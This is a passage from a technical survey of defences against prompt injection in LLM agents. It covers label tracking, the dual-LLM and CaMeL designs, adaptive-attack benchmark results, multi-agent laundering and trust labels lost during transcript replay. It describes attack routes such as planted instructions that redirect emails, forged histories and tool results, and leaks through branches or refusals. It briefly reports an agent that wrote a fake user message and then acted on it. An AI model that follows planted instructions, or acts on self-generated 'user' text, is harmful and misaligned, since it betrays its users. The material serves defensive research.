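The path check is closest to ordinary label tracking, and used alone, it stopped the attacks by blocking nearly all the work. The effect check was just as secure on these cases and far less disruptive, which is good evidence that knowing what the user asked for matters more than tracing every argument. The three-point loss doesn't hold everywhere, since full PACE lost almost ten points on these cases and half the completed tasks on a similar selection from another benchmark, AgentDyn.

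PACE's formal guarantee that untrusted data can't reach an unsafe action covers a strict version in which the harness always carries out the cut that the path check requires. Li and colleagues tested a more permissive version, which keeps most of its usefulness because it can let a blocked call through if the effect check accepts it. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to every call in that version. The effect check also needs a request specific enough to derive authority from. "Send this to my manager" names a recipient, but "deal with my inbox" authorises almost anything or almost nothing, depending on how the harness interprets it.

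PACE's matching detects a protected value that the model has copied or re-encoded in certain standard ways, but not one that it has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. A label on the whole conversation would cover all of these cases because it doesn't depend on recognising the text. Finer tracking is more precise but loses some of that coverage.

### Auditing paraphrased content after the fact

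NeuroTaint, the system Cai and colleagues built, looks for connections that matching misses. It works from the agent's log after the run, so it can't block anything, but it can use slower methods. For each sensitive action, it first checks whether words from an untrusted source reappear in the arguments, then whether the arguments are similar in meaning to the source. If neither test finds a connection, NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If the model answers no, the source probably influenced the decision even though none of its content was passed on.

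*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, found no benchmark that tests the complete chain from source to action. Cai and colleagues wrote their own, TaintBench. In half of its 400 scenarios, untrusted content reaches or influences a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 connections and raised 16 false alarms. In most of the 13 it missed, the content had been paraphrased repeatedly or held in the agent's memory for a while.

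FIDES found 108, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms in the same test. The false alarms are a fair measure of over-tainting, because FIDES treats an action as tainted whenever the agent has read something untrusted first. The misses are weaker evidence about the method, because 40 of them came from four of the 20 agent frameworks tested, where FIDES flagged nothing at all. That looks more like a problem with how the researchers connected it than a limit of label tracking. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, since FIDES is designed to block unsafe calls and doesn't try to establish whether a particular text influenced one. On InjecAgent, an existing benchmark of unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same.

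This kind of audit can help investigate an incident or find tools that need stricter limits. It can't replace a check before the action, because it comes too late to recall an email and relies on one model's estimate of what another would have done.

### Leaks that labels don't record

Every system that tracks labels depends on the first label being right. In one AgentDojo case that Zhong and colleagues tested, their harness trusted text written by the user, but that text could contain a planted instruction, and RTBAS didn't track it. The same could happen in the office assistant if the manager forwarded a newsletter, because the harness would trust the message and compute every later join correctly from a wrong label. The permitted readers can also be wrong, because an email's address list doesn't show who received it later.

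Tools can also lose labels between calls. Zhong and colleagues describe a messaging service with one tool that accepts private text and another that returns sent messages marked as public. Private text that goes through both tools comes back marked as public, even though the harness has followed its rules. A developer therefore has to check that both the harness and the tools preserve labels.

A second gap is that an agent can leak information without passing on any text. For example, it can reveal one bit by calling or not calling a tool whose use is visible to outsiders. Costa and colleagues prove that their method prevents private data from flowing directly into what an outsider sees, a property called explicit secrecy, but it doesn't prevent outsiders from inferring something from the agent's choice of actions. Non-interference, a stronger property, would prevent that too, but they consider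 it impractical because the agent could hardly make any visible call after reading something private.

Refusals can leak information in a similar way. When FIDES blocks a call, it tells the model so that the model can try another approach, and the model may infer something from the refusal about the data it couldn't read. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, April 2026) points out that a later message could pass on that inference without containing any labelled data. Chinaei's prototype records each refusal and blocks the next call because the refusal may have influenced it. This closed the leak in the one scenario that tested it, but it would also block a harmless call that followed a refusal, and over-tainting causes many refusals.

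## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

FIDES still lets the main model open hidden tool outputs when a task requires it. A stricter approach never shows untrusted text to the model that chooses the actions, so instructions in a stranger's email can't reach that model.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, divided the work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests, plans and calls tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, since a developer has to assume that it could start following a stranger's instructions at any time. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are as follows:

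1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text, sends it to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller puts the summary on the user's screen.

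The privileged model may receive an answer from the quarantined model only if the controller can check it completely, for example when the answer must be one of five fixed categories. FIDES later adopted both the variables and this exception.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes all the protection. It also treats whatever the user types as trusted, including text copied from elsewhere.

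Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich found another weakness, which is that an attacker can change the data that passes through a plan without changing the plan itself. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, saying that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model can plan every step without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from them. Someone who can write in the notes can make it return a different address, and the controller will send the document there. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal comparison of defences, gives a similar example in which the quarantined model copies the notes into a reply, which the plan then sends.

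### CaMeL turns the request into a program

The researchers' answer was CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), which they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It keeps the two models and adds labels to the data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program, in a restricted version of the Python language, that carries it out.
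2. An interpreter built for CaMeL runs the program one operation at a time and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model and specifies the type of answer, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it, and any value computed from others inherits their tags.
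5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tags on the arguments. It can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

Suppose the user tells the office assistant to find the meeting organiser's address in this week's mail and say that they will attend. The program might look like this:

```
mail = read_inbox(days=7)
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the organiser's address", mail, answer_type=EmailAddress)
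send_email(to=address, body="I will attend the meeting.")
```

When the interpreter reaches the last call, the values have these tags:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| mail | Everyone who wrote to the user this week | The user |
| address | The same people, through the quarantined model | The user |
| body | The user's request | Anyone |

A reasonable policy for send_email would have the interpreter send the message if the address is on the user's list of trusted contacts, and otherwise ask the user first, because the address came from the mail. A stranger posing as the organiser could get their own address into the program, but the user would see it before anything was sent. The stranger couldn't change the wording or add a second message. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents and their data, works through an almost identical program and finds that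 a planted instruction can't alter the subject or body.

CaMeL also allows the confirmation to the manager, which the harness blocked when it labelled the whole conversation. The program for that request is a single call to send_email. The policy allows the call because the user supplied both the recipient and the wording, and the model that wrote the program has never read the mail. If the user instead asks the assistant to send the manager a summary of the week's mail, the summary inherits the tags of the salary letter, and a policy that checks who may read the data will block the email.

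### What CaMeL guarantees, and where it leaks

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as confining an agent to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can select a branch already in the program, but can't add one. As with FIDES, a stranger who proposes a meeting may cause an unwanted calendar event, but can't make the assistant delete mail if no branch does that.

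The plan alone doesn't protect the values passed to each tool. CaMeL protects them with policies that somebody has to write and maintain. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the two-model design to agents that operate a screen, says that no method derives these policies automatically. Instead of policies, its system restricts how the planning model can call the quarantined model and adds redundant checks inside the quarantined model. CaMeL's policies also run only when the program reaches a tool call, which is sometimes unavoidable because the necessary facts aren't known earlier. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a check of the program before it runs.

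CaMeL doesn't try to prevent false content in an answer, such as wrong bank details in a summary. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded this kind of attack. The developers also demonstrated two ways to leak data from their own system, through indirect dependencies and through errors that an attacker triggers.

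An indirect dependency can arise whenever a program branches on private data. Suppose a program emails "yes" to a colleague if the salary letter mentions a raise and "no" if it doesn't. Both words were already in the program, so their tags allow anyone to read them, but the email still reveals whether the letter mentions a raise. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* confirms that tags that follow data but ignore branches are not enough for every plan. CaMeL's strict mode also tags values according to the conditions they depended on. This is meant to close the leak, but it puts restrictive tags on more values, so policies will block more calls.

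### What CaMeL costs

With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues cite these figures from the 2025 paper and add that no attack within its threat model succeeded. They also report that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Other researchers have found a much larger drop in task completion with CaMeL. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the CaMeL developers' own code and policies with five other models on three of AgentDojo's four settings. Without any attack, agents completed 26% to 53% of tasks with CaMeL and 63% to 90% with no defense. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, CaMeL lowered the rate from 89.5% to 38.6%.

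The choice of model probably explains much of the difference, because CaMeL's planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before the tool has run, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output first. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact format of each tool's output to the tool's description before the agents performed reasonably well, as CaMeL's developers had done. They tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which several agents share professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 with the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The loss seems to shrink as models improve, though it was still substantial for models released in 2026.

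The design has an incidental privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's computer could do the quarantined work. The company that runs the planning model would then never receive the user's mail.

### Six patterns and the freedom each gives up

CaMeL is the most elaborate of a family of designs. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argued that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and looked for useful agents that could. They described six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

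| Pattern | How it works | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Respond to results, or do anything the developer didn't foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any untrusted data | Change the plan because of what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which the system then combines with the others | Compare the documents' full texts |
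| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted data only through variables | Reason about what the variables contain |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Handle a situation the program doesn't cover |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the input once it has served its purpose | Consult the original wording later |

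Unlike the others, the last pattern protects against malicious instructions in the user's own prompt. For example, a customer might ask a company's customer service agent for a price and add an instruction to apply a large discount. The system turns the question into a database query and deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

The patterns also differ in what they leave exposed. With map-reduce, a malicious file can at worst be wrongly classified, for example as an invoice. Plan then execute protects much less if the planned tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant with a fixed plan to search for files and move them. Planted text can't make it use any other tool, but could still make it find sensitive files and put them on a public drive.

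For an assistant that handles email and a calendar, the paper considers it very unlikely that the choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data, and concludes that a fixed plan would have little downside in most cases. One of its own examples makes this look optimistic. The user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The assistant can plan the steps in advance (read the email, search the mailbox, reply), but the sender decides what it searches for. As the paper acknowledges, an attacker's email could have it look up something sensitive and hide that in the reply. The fixed plan already includes every step this attack needs, so the only remaining protection is a policy on what the reply may contain or a person who reads it carefully.

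### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

The planning model can write a program with a branch for anything it foresees, so it can handle "add the meeting to my calendar if there is one". "Do what my manager asks in her note" is much harder, because the model has to write the program without knowing whether the manager wants a report, a room booking or a reply to a client. It can't read the note to find out without giving up the protection.

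Researchers disagree about how common such tasks are, partly because they count them differently. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan as it works. Costa and colleagues instead counted tasks that depend on untrusted data, which made up more than 40% of those in the banking and Slack settings. Both counts can be right. For example, an agent can plan in advance to read a bill and then pay it, so the task doesn't require it to revise its plan. But the account to pay is written in the bill, which a stranger may have sent, so a label-based policy still has to refuse the payment or ask the user.

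Every task in AgentDyn, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, requires replanning. The 60 tasks involve shopping, managing software projects on GitHub and everyday errands, and take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message on a checkout page to log in first, so an agent that ignores every instruction it finds will fail.

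CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's tasks with any of the four main models tested, while three of those models completed between 52% and 60% with no defence. No attack on CaMeL succeeded either, but an agent that did nothing would also have resisted every attack. CaMeL scored zero partly because the benchmark's designers chose only tasks of the kind that a fixed program handles worst. CaMeL also needs policies written for each setting, which is why Ma and colleagues did not run it on AgentDyn. With a more careful setup, CaMeL might have done better, but it would still have had to write each program before seeing the checkout page.

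Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. In the most open group, the user names no action and asks the agent, for example, to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the standard AgentDojo attack succeeded in 43% of cases where the user specified everything, 64% where some details came from outside content and 88% where the action did. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, but the pattern makes sense because the user has given anyone who can edit the to-do list authority over the agent, and a planted item looks just like a real one. Separating instructions from data can't help when the user has asked the agent to treat the data as instructions.

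### Adaptive tests in 2026

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences with adaptive attacks in 2025, but none of those defences limited an agent's actions from outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues warned in 2026 that confidence in systems that do, such as CaMeL and FIDES, therefore rested mostly on tests with fixed attacks, as confidence in the earlier defences had.

Progent uses a language model to derive a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request and update it as the agent works. An ordinary program enforces the list. In one test on part of AgentDojo, with a small open model, Progent cut the success rate of the standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to mislead the model that updates the list succeeded 2.6% of the time. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that permissions of this kind become less reliable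 after the harness replaces the conversation with a summary.

This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one handwritten attack, didn't optimise it, and suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to follow it. The drawbacks are clearer. The agent completed 27% of its tasks under attack instead of 45%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

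In the broader *AutoDojo* study, Ma and colleagues test ten defences against planted instructions written by a language model. The attacking model learns only how often an instruction succeeded, not which defence is in use, and revises the instruction over six rounds. The table shows some of the results with GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard is a filter that removes suspicious sentences. DRIFT has a model plan the agent's calls and judge any departure from the plan. ROPE lets the main model read everything, but blocks a call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted content.

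| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks, fixed | AgentDojo attacks, adaptive | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 46.7% | 59.1% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% | 25.0% | 14.8% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 18.3% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 43.3% | 2.9% |
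| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Task completion is measured without attacks. The filter appeared perfect against fixed attacks but did worse once the attacker could adapt. So did DRIFT, which relies on a model's judgement while the agent runs. Adaptive attacks sometimes have a lower success rate than fixed ones because Ma and colleagues didn't let the adaptive attacker reuse an existing attack, which a real attacker could do.

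Across all five models, adaptive attacks on CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8% of the time, and every success was in the travel setting. Ma and colleagues don't explain the successes, but they may be attacks that only change the agent's answer, which Costa and colleagues excluded from their count.

CaMeL's result is good, but the test favors it because rewording an email can't influence a planning model that never sees the email. An attacker who knew that CaMeL was in use would target what it doesn't protect against, for example by supplying a false value that the policy accepts, exploiting a side channel or persuading the user to approve a call. Narisetty and colleagues include such attacks in their recommended test procedure, but neither they nor Ma and colleagues have run them against CaMeL.

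ROPE's results on AgentDyn suggest that an agent can keep most of its freedom to replan if the harness checks the origin of each argument instead of fixing the plan. However, ROPE shares a lead author with AutoDojo. ROPE also did less well with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the share of tasks completed fell from 36.7% to 25%. SARA, the system proposed in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, takes a similar approach. It records which actions each tool output seems to suggest. A later call that affects the outside world needs support from the user's request or from the results of calls that SARA has already authorised, and a suggestion gains no authority by reappearing in the history. In SARA's four main tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, at most 0.63% of attacks succeeded. Both systems give up CaMeL's central guarantee because they let untrusted text influence what the model tries to do, so their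 security depends entirely on the check that follows.

### When one agent calls another

Developers increasingly divide work among several agents, with one delegating to specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't make the whole system safe. In their demonstration, a user asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and another handled messaging. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted and never showed them to its planning model, but it then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent.

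The messaging agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's request. Its planning model therefore read the planted instruction as trusted text and wrote a program that also emailed the data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any system of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted source has some user request that breaks control-flow integrity.

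The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message, which the receiving planner reads, and variables, which it can only refer to by name. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool output, and the variables keep their tags when they pass to the next agent. In a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with separate copies of CaMeL and never with multi-CaMeL. These are averages across very different models. Without a defence, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. All the agents ran without policies, so the test measured only whether an attacker could change the plan.

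Compared with separate copies of CaMeL, the stricter protocol lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point with the two strongest models. It also works only if both agents support it. An agent from another supplier that accepts only plain messages can't receive the variables or their tags.

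## Why a replayed conversation can lose its labels

Labels can also disappear inside a single agent, between one step and the next. At each step, the harness sends the stored conversation to the model again, which is called replay. It has to do this because, as *Mockingbird* (2025) explains, most providers' interfaces keep no earlier messages. Even where a provider offers to store the conversation, some component has to restore it before the model can continue.

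Suppose the office assistant's harness has labelled the forty emails as untrusted and readable only by the user, and then restarts overnight. It rebuilds the conversation from its files, and the model reads the emails again. The harness restores the labels only if it saved them and can still interpret them. Otherwise, the stranger's email can influence the model as much as it did before the restart, but the checks on send_email no longer take it into account.

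### Three places for a label

A harness can store a trust label beside the text in a field of its own records, express it through the message's role, or write it into the text, for example as a warning wrapped around an email. The model sees the role and the text. A program that has to allow or refuse a tool call needs the field, because a role has only a few possible values and anyone can type a warning.

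Between one request and the next, the output of read_inbox goes through up to six steps:

1. **Storing:** the harness saves the emails with the role "tool" and a field that marks them as untrusted.
2. **Loading:** it reads the record back, perhaps after a restart.
3. **Converting:** it translates the record into the format that the provider accepts.
4. **Repairing:** it fixes anything the provider would reject, such as a tool call without a result.
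5. **Trimming:** it shortens or drops old content if the conversation is too long.
6. **Sending:** it transmits the finished copy to the provider.

Each step can affect the three kinds of label differently.

| Step | Field in the records | Role | Visible text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | Missing if the harness saves only the role and text | Can be wrong from the start | Missing if the harness adds it only to the copy it sends |
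| Loading | Lost if the program reading it expects another format | Normally unchanged | The harness can recreate it from the field |
| Converting | Often left out of the new format | Can change to one the provider supports | Normally unchanged |
| Repairing | Can become attached to the wrong call | Can change from "tool" to "assistant" | Can end up in the middle of a merged message |
| Trimming | Can disappear with the message | Can disappear with the message | Can lose its closing delimiter |
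| Sending | Normally stays behind | Sent | Sent |

Dropping the field at the last step does no harm as long as the harness checks its own copy before it runs the next tool call.

Converting a conversation between providers' formats affects the role most, because providers offer different roles. Anthropic's interface places tool results inside user messages. sg4tech's *Claude user role is not human* (2026), a small project, examined one Claude Code history and found that 86.7% of the records with the role "user" were not plausibly human input; most "user" records came from tools or from Claude Code itself. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that a choice the user clicks can also be recorded as a tool result, although it lists this as believed rather than tested.

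If a harness calculates a conversation's label only from the messages left after trimming, the label can be wrong. Suppose the harness drops the forty emails but keeps the reply that the model wrote after reading them. The reply is tainted, but if the harness never stored a label for it, the shortened conversation will be treated as trusted.

### OpenClaw's messages between sessions

OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers, has a tool called sessions_send that lets an agent in one session send a prompt to another session. Until February 2026, OpenClaw stored that prompt in the receiving session as an ordinary user message. GitHub's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026) explains that neither the receiving agent nor a program reading the transcript could distinguish it from something the user had typed. An agent that had followed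 a stranger's instructions could therefore have passed them on as if they came from the user. GitHub rated the flaw high severity, but its advisory reports no actual attack.

Version 2026.2.13 added a field that records that the message came from another session and, where available, which session, channel and tool. It also added a visible marker at the start of the text that gives the model similar information. The role is still "user" for compatibility with providers, according to OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene*.

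In the first version of OpenClaw's fix, the harness wrote the field when it stored the message and added the marker in memory when it rebuilt the conversation. The current version also adds the marker to each new message immediately, so it is there the first time the model processes the message. If OpenClaw loads an older record that has the field but no marker, it recreates the marker from the field. It can't recreate the marker for messages stored before the fix, because they don't have the field.

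OpenClaw labels web content in the same two places but treats the field differently. In *fix(security): harden untrusted web tool transcripts*, the harness wraps the output of several browser tools in a visible warning and sets an "untrusted" field in a part of the result called details. It then removes all the details from anything it prepares for the model, including the input for summaries. The details could contain raw text from a web page, which would otherwise reach the model without the wrapper. OpenClaw describes the removal as a way to reduce the risk of prompt injection through replay.

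Losing a field can therefore be deliberate and even sensible. The visible warning still reaches the model, but a program that checks the next tool call has to look for the field in the stored record, because the model's copy no longer has it. The user may see neither the warning nor the field. OpenClaw strips the wrapper from its chat window to reduce clutter, so the web text looks like any other text.

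### Changes that satisfy a provider

OpenClaw keeps its transcripts in a database and makes most of its repairs only to a temporary copy. The stored record can therefore stay accurate while the model reads something rather different. OpenClaw's documentation describes several such changes:

- **Metadata:** OpenClaw attaches information about a run to its stored tool results but leaves it out of the tool outputs that it sends through OpenAI's Responses interface.
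- **Merged messages:** Some interfaces require user and assistant messages to alternate, so OpenClaw joins adjacent user messages into one. Amazon Bedrock's Converse interface still needs this, while newer Claude models on Anthropic's own interface receive the messages separately.
- **Missing tools:** On interfaces that copy OpenAI's Chat Completions format, OpenClaw replays a past call to a tool that is no longer available as assistant text, together with the result.
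- **Context added by the harness:** OpenClaw sends this under the system or developer role to OpenAI-compatible interfaces, but as a labelled user message to Anthropic's.

The documentation describes all of these as format changes and doesn't report an attack that relies on any of them, but they could still weaken a label. If OpenClaw merges a message from another session with one that the user typed, the marker at the start of the message from the other session remains, but the model has to work out where that message ends. OpenClaw's developers seem aware of this kind of problem, since they normally keep context added by the harness separate from user input to preserve its authority.

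On these interfaces, earlier outputs from a tool that is no longer connected reach the model under the assistant role, the one for its own words. A user who becomes worried about strangers' emails might disconnect read_inbox. This stops new emails from entering the conversation, but the old ones stay, now under the assistant role. The user needs a new conversation to get rid of them.

Repairs can also create a tool result that no tool returned. If a result is missing, OpenClaw inserts an error with a warning that the outcome is unknown and that the model should check before repeating anything with side effects. If a result has become separated from its call, OpenClaw moves it only when it could belong to exactly one unresolved call. OpenClaw does this matching before it rewrites the calls' identifiers to fit the provider's format (Mistral requires nine letters or digits). A harness that keeps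 its labels in a separate table, indexed by those identifiers, has to account for the rewriting too, or its labels may no longer match any result.

Developers of other harnesses have also had trouble with replay. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug repeated this at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The bug removed reasoning rather than trust labels. Users may find a lost trust label harder to notice, because the agent may work normally until someone attacks it.

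Other reported errors look like label failures but may have a different cause. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, describes Claude Code sending messages to itself and then attributing them to the user. Young, in *Edward James Young's Shortform*, reports something similar from agents monitoring training runs on their own. In Young's account, Claude Code wrote the supposed user message and then acted on it. The model could have generated text in the user's style even if the harness stored and replayed every message correctly, so neither report establishes a fault in replay.

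### When the text survives and the label doesn't

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this failure in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*. They tested DeepSeek Harness, which lets users add independently written plugins. One plugin, Airlock, labels sources by trust and limits what the agent may do while an untrusted source is relevant. The researchers gave Airlock a rule to refuse file edits in that situation.

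They then changed only where Airlock wrote its log. To apply the new setting, the harness discarded the running copy of the plugin and started a new one. Airlock had kept its labels in the old copy, so the new copy treated the conversation as user input and allowed the forbidden edit. Under Airlock's built-in rules, the same change allowed a command that the plugin had blocked after the model read a note from an MCP tool, although the note was still in the model's input.

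A second failure arose during compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary and keeps the recent part word for word. The harness's developers had renamed the fields that record which part the summary replaced, but Airlock still looked for the old names. If the untrusted source was in the recent part, Airlock missed it and allowed the edit.

Xia and colleagues tried several repairs. The table shows how each version handled the forbidden edit, and the last column shows whether it still allowed harmless work.

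| Version of Airlock | After compaction | After compaction and a settings change | Harmless work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Allowed if the source remained word for word | Not tested | Allowed |
| Reads the new field names | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rebuilds labels from the harness's history | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Saves labels in a separate journal | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
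| Keeps no labels and refuses summaries of unknown origin | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The repair in the second row works after compaction but fails at the next settings change, because the labels are still in the plugin's temporary memory. Testing only compaction would miss this failure. The successful versions either saved the labels elsewhere or could reconstruct them. A planning plugin for Pi, another harness, similarly recovered its restriction from the session log after a reload.

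Xia and colleagues chose their cases to expose such problems, and the DeepSeek Harness versions were developer previews. The results show that ordinary maintenance can remove a label, but not how often it does.

### A genuine result in the wrong task

A replayed tool output can keep an accurate trust label and still mislead the agent if it returns in the wrong task. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one task checks the status of order 1837 and another is supposed to cancel order 2941. The first task's result comes from a trustworthy tool and nobody alters it, but the harness delivers it to the second task, and the agent cancels order 1837.

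Zhi and colleagues tested eight models in three agent frameworks and seven kinds of work, such as email and banking. When they replayed a result into an unrelated task, the agent left its environment in the wrong state 64.9% of the time on average. The model mattered far more than the framework, with average error rates of 1.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 96.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers caused every mix-up themselves, so these figures measure how agents respond to mix-ups, not how often harnesses cause them. Such mix-ups do happen, though, and Zhi and colleagues cite a flaw in MCP's TypeScript software kit that could deliver correct responses to the wrong client.

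When the runtime checked whether each result was valid for the current task, the errors disappeared in the settings tested, and agents could still recover from legitimate interruptions. A "trusted" label alone doesn't establish what a result is evidence about, so a provenance record needs to include the task and the call that produced the output as well as the tool's name.

### History that someone else supplies

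The opposite fault occurs when a harness accepts a conversation from outside and treats everything in it as genuine. *Trusted Message History*, guidance for the Strands Agents toolkit for building agents, warns that a history contains tool calls and tool results as well as text. Whoever supplies the history can invent a result that no tool returned, and the model may base its next step on that result.

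In the toolkit's Python version, if the last message in the history contains a tool call, the agent runs it without consulting the model. Whoever wrote the history therefore chooses both the tool and its arguments, and even a model that resisted every prompt injection couldn't prevent the call. The guidance gives developers code that removes such calls from the end of a history, but warns that forged results and injected text elsewhere still reach the model. Its preferred remedy is to build the history only from the application's own records, in storage that nobody else can write to.

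Many websites have broken this rule. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined 17 plugins that add AI chatbots to websites. Some kept the conversation on a server or with the model's provider. Eight of them, found on about 8,000 sites, had the visitor's browser send the history with each message and didn't check whether the visitor had changed it. Seven of the eight accepted forged messages under both the system and assistant roles, and the other accepted forged assistant messages. (A site with a plugin doesn't necessarily have a working chatbot. In a check of 200 sites, 125 did.)

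Attackers who forged the history were three to eight times as successful at getting a chatbot to do things its owner hadn't intended, such as writing code. This is some of the best evidence that roles affect a model's behavior in real products. It qualifies Ye and colleagues' finding that writing style matters more than the tag, though the attackers here could invent whole exchanges as well as change a tag. Seven plugins also placed text collected from the website under the system role, so a customer's review could get the highest rank without any forgery.

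None of the eight plugins initially showed site owners any sign of forged messages. After Kaya and colleagues reported the problem, the developers of the most popular plugin fixed it. Another plugin remained vulnerable but began to log a warning when it detected forged histories.

Microsoft gives similar advice for AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to the programs people use to talk to them. According to its *Security considerations*, a client with direct access could add its own system, assistant and tool messages. Microsoft recommends putting a trusted server in between, which accepts only the user's text and builds the rest of the message list itself. Microsoft also lists chat history storage among the boundaries developers should protect.

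An integrity check can detect changes to a stored history, but it doesn't replace a trust label. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) points out that such a check shows that the text is what the system stored, not that it is true. A stranger's email passes if nobody has changed it since it arrived.

### Rules for storing and checking labels

The OpenClaw advisory advised users who couldn't install the fix immediately to "not use role alone as an authority boundary". The harness should write a provenance field when the text arrives, store it with the message, and use it to decide what to allow. It can then recreate the role and the visible warning for whichever provider it uses.

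If the field is missing, the harness should treat the text as untrusted, just as an MCP client should assume the worst about a tool without annotations. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) records a case from April in which text without the field was treated as trusted. An outside service could trigger a background run through a webhook (an automatic message from one program to another), and OpenClaw queued the run's output for the main session without the field "trusted: false", so it appeared as a trusted system event. GitLab rated the severity low because the mistake could strengthen a prompt injection but didn't bypass the assistant's login, tool policy or sandbox. Two weeks earlier, GitLab had recorded another case where less trusted background output became a trusted event.

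A correct label also has no effect if the system doesn't check it. OpenClaw has a check that is supposed to reduce an agent's authority when untrusted content starts a run. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026), the check skipped some webhook events that carried such content, so the run could keep authority similar to the owner's. Developers therefore have to find every way text can enter a session, including through background jobs and queues, and apply the check to each.

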